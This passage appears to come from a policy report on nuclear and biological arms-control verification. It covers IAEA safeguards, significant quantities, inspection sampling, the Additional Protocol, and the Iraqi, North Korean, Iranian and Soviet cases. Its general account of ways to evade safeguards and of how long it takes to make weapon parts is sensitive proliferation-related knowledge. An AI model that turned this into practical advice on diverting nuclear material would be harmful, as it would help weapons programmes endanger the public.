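The Glossary lists several ways to defeat these checks, including falsifying records, tampering with cameras, using dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are visiting. A cheater can also hide a theft within the measurement error, which is hardest to prevent in plants that handle powders and liquids. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. Monthly accounts would reduce the uncertainty to about 7 kg per month, but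 a thief who took 700 grams a month would still have enough for a bomb within a year.

This is why the IAEA wants more than bookkeeping at such plants. It runs an on-site laboratory jointly with the Japanese government at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, as the Japanese diplomat Shimizu told the IAEA's governing board in *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026).

### How much, and how soon

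The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium it is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

The Glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The last column of the table below gives the traditional timeliness goals, which are how quickly the IAEA aimed to detect a diversion under the inspection criteria it developed between 1988 and 1995.

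| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
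| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

A state that diverts nuclear material already in metal form could finish the weapon parts before the next monthly inspection. Seals and cameras that transmit data can give earlier warning, but only if the state allows the transmission. The IAEA now sets its goals country by country, so the old inspection intervals no longer apply everywhere.

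The estimates are short because they pessimistically assume that the state has already built its workshops, practised on substitute metals, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. In effect, the IAEA assumes it will have missed all of this work.

Some critics think the significant quantities are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper linked to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, cites the group's proposal to cut them to 1 kg for plutonium and about 3 kg for highly enriched uranium, roughly an eighth of the current figures. The paper also notes that 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20% counts as one significant quantity, but could be enriched further to yield about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or roughly three significant quantities.

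### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a large store. Suppose it holds N items and a cheater has to tamper with k of them to obtain one significant quantity. If inspectors choose n items at random, each tampered item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping, and all k escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^k. Setting this equal to b, the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept, gives the sample they need:

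**n = N × (1 − b^(1/k))**

Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium, and a cheater needs four of them. To keep the chance of missing the cheating to 10%, inspectors must check 44 containers. If they accept a 50% chance, they need to check only 16.

If one significant quantity were 1 kg, as the critics propose, the cheater would need to empty only half a container. With k = 1 and b = 10%, the sample rises from 44 to 90. The amount of material assumed necessary for a bomb therefore affects how many inspectors the IAEA needs.

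A cheater may also take a little from many containers. Removing 500 grams from each of 16 raises k to 16, and inspectors then need only 14 checks under the formula. But each check must be precise enough to detect that a quarter of a container's plutonium is missing, whereas a crude radiation reading might expose an empty container. Inspectors therefore usually combine many quick measurements with a few accurate ones.

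Deterrence may require less than this. In the base example of the compliance inequality, a detection chance of 11% per period was enough, which inspectors could achieve by checking three of the 100 containers. The IAEA has good reason to aim higher, because a state that finishes its bomb before inspectors discover the cheating keeps the bomb.

The formula does not account for measurement error or undeclared sites. It counts every tampered item that an inspector checks as detected. Even if inspectors measured all 100 containers perfectly, they would learn nothing about a building that the state had never declared.

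### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found no fuel missing. Yet from the early 1980s Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. Iraq also had sites for enrichment and weapons work elsewhere. Its main enrichment method used large magnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this technique during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it.

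As Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the safeguards system largely missed Iraq's programme. It came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks taking the magnet equipment out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

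The IAEA had the right to ask for a special inspection at an undeclared site, but it needed some idea of where to look, and in practice it inspected only what states declared. Iraq was therefore likely to be caught if it took fuel from its reactors, but very unlikely to be caught if it built its own enrichment plant. It chose to build the plant, as the monitoring view predicts.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from fuel it had declared to inspectors. Inspectors visited about twice a year, so Iraq might have finished between visits. Allied bombing stopped the effort in January 1991, so the case doesn't show whether inspectors would have caught it.

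### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began to revise its methods so that it could check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It could make some changes under existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers. In May 1997 its board approved a model agreement granting these powers, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to accept. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol gives inspectors wider access to information and sites so that they can also look for undeclared activities.

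A state with a protocol also reports its uranium mines, its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see any building at a declared nuclear site, normally with a day's notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere. The state may cover equipment unrelated to safeguards, which eases the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to openly refuse inspectors to keep them out of the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

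By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of the 144, 138 had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and six had a more limited kind. By June 2026, the number with both a protocol and a comprehensive agreement had risen to 140, Shimizu reported.

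After a state accepts the protocol, the IAEA studies the whole country before it gives its strongest assurance, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It has reached this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Without a protocol, the IAEA can vouch only for the material that a state has declared, and it can't always do that. Iran, for example, has kept inspectors from verifying its highly enriched uranium. In mid-2025 another 13 states still had an old exemption, meant for countries with little nuclear material, that suspends the IAEA's right to inspect. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about them.

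These numbers may make the protocol look more effective than it is, because it is voluntary and governments with nothing to hide are the most likely to accept it. A clean record among them is therefore weak evidence of deterrence, as Downs and colleagues argued about easy treaties. A refusal is more informative, although some governments refuse because they resent giving up more while the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

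The IAEA now also plans its inspections around the routes by which each state could get bomb material. For example, a state might take used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly extract bomb material from it at a declared plant and convert that material to metal at an undeclared site. Analysts estimate how long each route would take, and the IAEA puts more effort into routes that take less than two years or use the most sensitive material. To detect the secret steps, it combines visits under the protocol with analysis of satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It had not yet adapted the method to states without a protocol.

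The protocol covers little of the weapons work itself. A state does not have to declare computer models of a bomb, tests of shaped explosives or the manufacture of detonators if they involve no nuclear material. An inspector may come across such work, or an intelligence agency may pass on a tip, but the IAEA has no general right to search a country's military laboratories for it.

### Satellites, AI and concealment

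Commercial satellites now photograph much of the earth daily, and thermal sensors can detect a reactor's heat. The IAEA is developing AI tools for safeguards, and software can already pick out unusual movements in long camera recordings for inspectors. Intelligence agencies use similar methods to find suspicious purchases in shipping and financial records. But Allison and Herzog caution that software still has trouble finding nuclear sites by itself, because states disguise them.

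New technology also helps cheaters. Language models can explain technical steps that once required experienced specialists. Metal 3D printers might let a state make its own centrifuge parts and avoid the foreign purchases that exposed some earlier programmes. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that states will find this easy, since many have struggled to absorb complex technology. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because people everywhere already use it for ordinary work. A proliferator would still need fissile material, and Allison and Herzog accept that physics and the supply of materials limit how much AI can help.

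Their model sets a cheater's ability to hide, P, against the world's ability to detect, D. (P here is not the payoff P of the compliance inequality.) Both are index numbers, which start at 20 and 50. The chance of detection is:

**0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))**

A cheater who is 10 points behind has a 98% chance of being detected, while one who is 10 points ahead has a 12% chance. Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every twenty years on average and let P grow at three different speeds. They compare two modest improvements in detection, in years 3 and 7, with three larger ones in years 1, 3 and 6.

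| Time for concealment technology to double at first | Undetected attempts expected in ten years, modest improvements | With larger and earlier improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| About 2 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Better detection nearly eliminates the risk of undetected cheating if concealment improves slowly, but has almost no effect if concealment improves very fast. If easier concealment also tempts more states to cheat, undetected attempts in the fastest case rise to 1.44 on average, with a 76% chance of at least one. Improving detection two years sooner often helps more than doubling the improvement.

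Allison and Herzog say the model is a way to think about the race, not a forecast. Its starting values make detection almost certain, although the IAEA aims for only about a 90% chance of detecting large diversions. The fastest case gives 0.40 undetected attempts per decade, close to the basic model's maximum of 0.45, which comes from one attempt in twenty years and at least a 10% chance of detection. The 0.40 figure therefore mostly reflects the assumption that AI will soon defeat nearly all detection. The argument about timing is more useful, since detection has usually improved only after a scandal, as it did after Iraq.

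### How the secret programmes came to light

Allison and Herzog count four clear secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Routine inspection of declared material exposed few of them. Defeat in the Gulf War exposed Iraq's effort. An exile group publicised Iran's hidden sites in 2002, and Israeli intelligence found a reactor Syria was building, which Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors did better in North Korea in 1992, when their samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had made. In Iran and Syria, their samples later helped confirm what others had reported.

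This record supports the monitoring view if monitoring includes spies, satellites and defectors. The secret programmes in Iraq, Iran and Syria were all discovered before they produced a bomb, which is the kind of early warning that deterrence requires. The support for inspecting declared sites alone is much weaker. Iraq hid its programme for about a decade under regular inspection, and Syria had nearly finished a reactor when it was discovered.

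The count is biased because it cannot include programmes that are still secret. A state that had secretly built a bomb would probably have tested it or hinted at it by now, because an unknown weapon deters nobody, but one that had secretly finished the design and stopped there would have no such reason to reveal itself.

Allison and Herzog also mention about ten technologically advanced NPT members that know how to make fissile material but have not built weapons. Inspection may reassure these countries about one another, but it cannot explain why each of them holds back. Powerful allies protect several of them, and some may not want a bomb.

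Iraq may offer the best evidence that inspection restrains a state that wants a bomb. By the 1980s it had reactor fuel with enough highly enriched uranium for perhaps one bomb, but it left the fuel alone and spent most of a decade and a great deal of money on enrichment plants, which were still unfinished when the 1991 Gulf War began. Safeguards may have caused this delay by making the fuel too risky to use. But Iraq wanted an arsenal, so it may have left the fuel alone because it was not enough for more than one bomb. Iraq did try to use the fuel in 1990, which suggests that its leaders were willing to break the seals once they needed a weapon quickly.

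## What follows when nuclear cheating is found?

Inspectors found signs of cheating in North Korea within months of their first visit. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA in until May 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, in one batch in 1990. Inspectors wiped dust from equipment at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and measured the americium in it. Americium builds up as plutonium ages, so the amount shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated at least three batches between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had hidden some plutonium, but nobody could tell whether it was a few grams or enough for a bomb or two.

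North Korea tested its first bomb fourteen years later. Other governments had plenty of warning, so the case is a test of punishment rather than of monitoring.

### North Korea

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste stores, which American satellite pictures showed North Korea trying to disguise. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the fuel rods they needed to determine how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States sought sanctions and considered bombing the nuclear site at Yongbyon.

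The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended the crisis. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA supervision. It also stopped building two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. North Korea did not have to account for the missing plutonium until the new reactors were well under way.

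The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, but during that time North Korea was also buying enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan's network. The Americans were behind on their commitments too. The first new reactor was due around 2003, but its builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. That October, American officials confronted Pyongyang about enrichment, and oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 stored fuel rods. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

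| Response | Cost to North Korea | Why it did not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council appeal, 1993 | Almost nothing | China opposed sanctions |
| Threat of sanctions and air strikes, 1994 | A freeze on plutonium, in exchange for oil and reactors | North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so Washington preferred a deal, which left secret enrichment unchecked |
| End of oil deliveries, 2002 | 500,000 tonnes of oil a year, and eventually the reactors | It also ended North Korea's reason to keep the freeze |
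| Report to the Security Council, 2003 | Nothing, as the Council took no action | China preferred talks |
| American action against a bank in Macau, 2005 | Access to about $25 million, and to other banks that took fright | North Korea already had the plutonium |
| UN sanctions after the test, 2006 | Trade in arms and luxury goods | North Korea already had a bomb |

North Korea's heaviest penalties came late. UN sanctions in 2016 and 2017 banned most of its exports, and the value of its exports fell by about 86% in 2018, according to South Korea's trade agency. North Korea kept its weapons, and in 2025 SIPRI estimated that it had about 50 warheads. As in the compliance model, a penalty cannot deter much if it arrives after the cheater has what it wanted. The penalties also may not last. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel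 that monitored the sanctions.

Critics of the Agreed Framework say that it rewarded cheating, and supporters say that it stopped the plutonium programme. The supporters have the better case on plutonium, because North Korea never finished the two large reactors. Enrichment is harder to judge. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which proves that the programme became real but not how far it had advanced in 2002. Cutting off the oil punished North Korea for an enrichment programme that was probably years from producing a bomb, and within months the country was working on plutonium for several bombs.

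### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran seemed easier to punish because its economy depended on selling oil. After an exile group exposed its hidden sites in 2002, Iran paused enrichment and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006. Talks with Britain, France and Germany then failed, and Iran resumed enrichment. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

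Those sanctions did not stop the programme, which grew from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. Much harsher American and European measures from 2012 roughly halved Iran's oil exports. But the United States also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely, so the penalties alone do not explain the deal that followed.

Under the deal, Iran could run up to 5,060 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant for ten years. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 202.8 kg of it. Inspectors could monitor its centrifuge workshops for twenty years and its uranium mines for twenty-five. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, it had to settle the dispute within 24 days or be in breach. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this monitoring, including the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year.

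In exchange, Iran got relief from sanctions, with a clause for restoring them. Normally any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Under this clause, a party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions without its rivals' agreement. The Council resolution printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) ended all its provisions, including this one, ten years after the deal's adoption.

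The inspections worked. Until 2019 the IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water, which some reactors need. President Trump nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried to save its trade. Their special payment channel completed only one transaction because European companies feared American penalties. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, citing a clause that let it reduce its commitments if others broke theirs. In 2020 inspectors could still use the Additional Protocol to take samples at a disputed site, according to Crisis Group, which researches armed conflict. Iran ended that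 access in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60% two months later.

| | Under the 2015 deal | June 2025, before the strikes | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Enriched uranium | At most 202.8 kg | About 9,875 kg | Unknown |
| Time to make uranium for one bomb | About a year | Probably a week or two | Unknown |
| Inspectors' access | Nuclear plants, centrifuge workshops, mines and suspicious sites | Declared nuclear plants | One power station |

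The sanctions clause protected the other parties if Iran cheated, but Iran had no comparable protection if the United States changed its mind. This matters for deterrence because a government that expects to lose its reward whatever it does has little reason to keep complying. Let r be the chance in each period that the other side ends the agreement for its own reasons, leaving everyone with P. Then d × (1 − r) replaces d in the compliance inequality. In the base example, the detection chance needed to deter cheating rises from 11% to 23% if r is 10%, and to 48% if r is 25%. If r is above about 44%, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating.

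Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year after the United States withdrew, which makes it hard to argue that Iran was only waiting for a chance to cheat. Still, nobody can know whether it would have stayed within the limits if the United States had remained in the deal. Iran had hidden nuclear work before, and the limits on centrifuges would have loosened from 2026.

### Inspectors after the strikes

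On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Before the strikes, the IAEA had reported "no indication" of a systematic Iranian programme to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

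The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but they also ended most inspections, which had been nearly daily. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's most sensitive stock as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that stock, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes that over 200 kg of the stock remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

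The IAEA traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of this material within a month. By December 2026 it had gone almost eighteen months without checking it. Satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly coming and going at an Isfahan tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what they carried. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA cancelled its first visit to the plant when the strikes began, and still did not know exactly where it was.

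In August 2025, about seven weeks before the 2015 clause expired, Britain, France and Germany used it to bring back the old UN sanctions. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out steps for restoring inspections, but Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for information on the uranium. The sanctions had returned by then, as the clause provided, but Iran did not give inspectors more access. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections until it visited the Bushehr power station in June.

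The formal penalty took much longer than the bombing. After its finding of June 2025, the board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three. That was fifteen months after the finding, and Iran could once have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in a week or two. Russia and China voted against and can veto new sanctions, so Ali Vaez of Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

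Iran blames the attackers for the loss of monitoring. Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reported that Iran's ambassador in Vienna told the board his country would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its material and sites. ABNA, a news agency close to the government, reported in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* that Iranian officials also fear the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose new targets. This is the danger behind Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. Inspections probably added little to the first attacks, since the main plants were already well known, but inspectors who found the surviving uranium would also be locating the target for a future strike.

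The fear is convenient for a government with something to hide, and Iran's legal duties apply regardless, but the attacks made the fear more believable. The attacks may have set back Iran's ability to build a bomb by years while making a smaller, hidden effort harder to detect.

There was little sign of a settlement by the end of 2026. A June memorandum on ending the war had allowed 60 days for talks, but that period passed without a final agreement. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*,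 2026).

On 4 December President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was still ready to negotiate, although the other side had attacked it three times during earlier talks. TASR's *Pezeškiján*, citing Reuters, reported that Tehran wanted guarantees against further attacks and compensation for the damage. The demand for guarantees is partly about r, the risk that compliance will again go unrewarded.

### Allies who stopped, and South Africa

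Pressure has worked better on governments that depended on the country applying it. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. Seoul arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that it could lose loans for a power reactor and that the purchase could damage the alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase the next year.

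Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel. It promised in the 1970s to stop reprocessing, but its military later resumed secret work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at its nuclear institute who was also a CIA informant, left for the United States. The US government then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor and dismantle the plutonium facility.

In both cases one government could impose the penalty without a UN vote, and the target had no other protector. The United States also offered protection, which made a bomb less necessary. In the inequality, the alliance raised R and the threat to end it lowered P. These two effects are hard to separate because the threat worked only while the protection was worth having.

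The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that threats of sanctions mostly succeed before a weapons programme begins. Governments that depend on the United States and expect sanctions don't start one, so the states that Washington actually punishes are the ones least vulnerable to sanctions. If he is right, North Korea and Iran make sanctions look less effective than they are. His argument is plausible, but it relies on programmes that never began, and governments may have had other reasons for not starting them.

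Washington's other interests also affect the response. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, but restored large-scale aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build the bomb. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. The IAEA's board expressed concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. The amount was tiny and South Korea cooperated, but its alliance with the United States probably helped too.

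South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It secretly made six bombs, despite a UN arms embargo and international isolation over apartheid. President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme after taking office in 1989. Workers dismantled the bombs, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk revealed in March 1993 that the weapons had existed. IAEA inspectors compared the remaining uranium with years of production records and found no sign that South Africa had kept any bombs.

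By 1989 South Africa's bombs had lost much of their purpose. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Soviet influence in the region was fading, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some observers add that his government did not want a future black-majority government to inherit the weapons. Sanctions made normal relations more attractive, but they had not stopped South Africa from building the bombs. It gave them up when T fell and R rose, before it was bound by the treaty.

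### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Kennedy was warning of a danger, so the difference between his numbers and the outcome doesn't measure what the NPT achieved.

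Sceptics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty say that few states have nuclear weapons because of alliances, the cost of a bomb and the many states that never wanted one. The timing often fits either explanation. Sweden, for example, abandoned its nuclear weapons plans in 1968, the year it signed the treaty. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct statistically for the fact that states with little interest in the bomb are more likely to join, and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. No such correction can fully account for what governments privately wanted.

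South Korea's case suggests that a treaty and outside pressure can work together. American pressure changed the country's policy, and ratifying the NPT gave the United States and others a standard by which to judge its later conduct. Without the treaty, inspectors would also have had no right to take the samples that exposed North Korea. The treaty probably did more to help others detect violations than to make states want to hold back, and its supporters probably overstate the second effect.

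### New START and the failed review conference

The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, no longer have any agreed limits on their nuclear weapons. New START, which set the last ones, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to eighteen inspections of the other a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. By early 2025 American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but without inspections they could not be sure.

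New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had used its only permitted extension in 2021 and had not negotiated a successor. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no formal agreement followed. For the first time since 1994, no treaty limits the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Adding warheads would no longer violate New START, but the NPT also commits both countries to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons see that commitment as part of what they were promised in return for not acquiring them.

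Three months later the NPT review conference failed. The draft final document said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text. Iran rejected the criticism and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward for adoption. The previous two review conferences had also failed, in 2022 after Russia objected to wording about its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and in 2015 after the United States blocked a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East.

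Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them. That may be difficult when the dispute concerns the main current case of non-compliance. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

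A failed conference is much less serious than a breach. Any member can block a final document, because adopting one requires consensus, but every duty in the treaty stays in force without it. A breach can give a state material or knowledge that it keeps. There has been little connection between failed conferences and breaches. The 1990 conference also ended without a final document, yet South Africa, China and France joined the treaty within two years. The 2010 conference agreed on a long action plan, but Iran and North Korea continued their programmes.

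Repeated failure could still weaken members' reasons to comply if it leads them to expect the treaty to collapse. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". An Iranian withdrawal would damage the treaty more directly because, though legal, it would end the safeguards agreement that obliges Iran to admit inspectors. In September 2026 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). By late November members of Iran's parliament had registered bills to leave the treaty, the Russian magazine Profil reported.

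## Why did the biological weapons ban fail to stop secret programmes?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no agency like the IAEA to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Defectors, visiting scientists and historians have since revealed enough about that programme to test the explanations of why states cheat.

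### A ban on purposes

The treaty bans organisms according to their intended use and has no list of forbidden ones. A member may keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, but keeping the same culture for a weapon is illegal. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of meeting reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, calls this rule the "general purpose criterion". It covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, so the ban does not go out of date as biology advances. But an inspector who identified a bacterium would still have to infer its purpose from the quantities, the equipment and whether the owner's explanation makes sense.

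Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in the late 1960s. Its 1969 draft also banned research aimed at making such weapons and provided for UN investigations of alleged use, but the final treaty included neither provision. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Moscow at first opposed separating biological from chemical weapons, changed its position in 1971, and then negotiated the final text with Washington.

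The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors. The United States did not insist on them, partly because it had already given up its own biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Inspectors would also have had a harder job than those who check nuclear material, because microbes multiply and a state that kept one vial could later replace everything it had destroyed.

A treaty member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and the Council rejected its proposal for an inquiry.

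### Why the United States stopped

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. He was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The decision let him make a concession on a related subject while the army kept its tear gas.

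His advisers also had strategic reasons. The effects of biological weapons depended on the weather and took days to appear, and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also relatively cheap, so many countries might acquire them, which would leave a rich nuclear power worse off. In the compliance model, the weapons added little to T, and Washington hoped that giving them up would discourage others from acquiring them.

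Christopher Davis, who had worked on biological weapons for British intelligence, argues in *Nuclear blindness* (1999) that Nixon's announcement gave the false impression that the American programme had failed to produce usable weapons. He says that Western governments then stopped looking for other countries' programmes. Experts retired or moved to other jobs, and agencies closed their intelligence desks.

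Even in the United States, officials did not fully obey Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against the president's orders. The amount was tiny compared with a military stockpile, but the case shows that a secret service does not always follow a leader's decision.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet leaders decided to establish a large new programme based on advances in biotechnology around the time Nixon ended the US programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like an ordinary pharmaceutical enterprise, ran much of the new Soviet programme.

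The Soviet programme had five military microbiology facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The other institutes were under the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, though many knew only their own part. Some factories made civilian products and would have switched to weapons only in a war, so an inspector could have visited one without finding a stockpile.

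In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance, and that senior officers knew of the accident but did not tell city officials or the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. That November, an émigré magazine published reports of a military accident.

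The United States raised the outbreak with the Soviet Union in 1980. Soviet officials repeated their claim that contaminated meat was the cause and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western experts disagreed about whether to believe them. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto was certain.

The accident seems to count against the view that states hold back when they would suffer the harm themselves. It killed Soviet citizens, but the government moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan and continued the programme. The people harmed had no say in the programme, and secrecy kept them from learning the cause. The expected harm to the country may have been large while h, the harm that the decision-makers counted, remained small.

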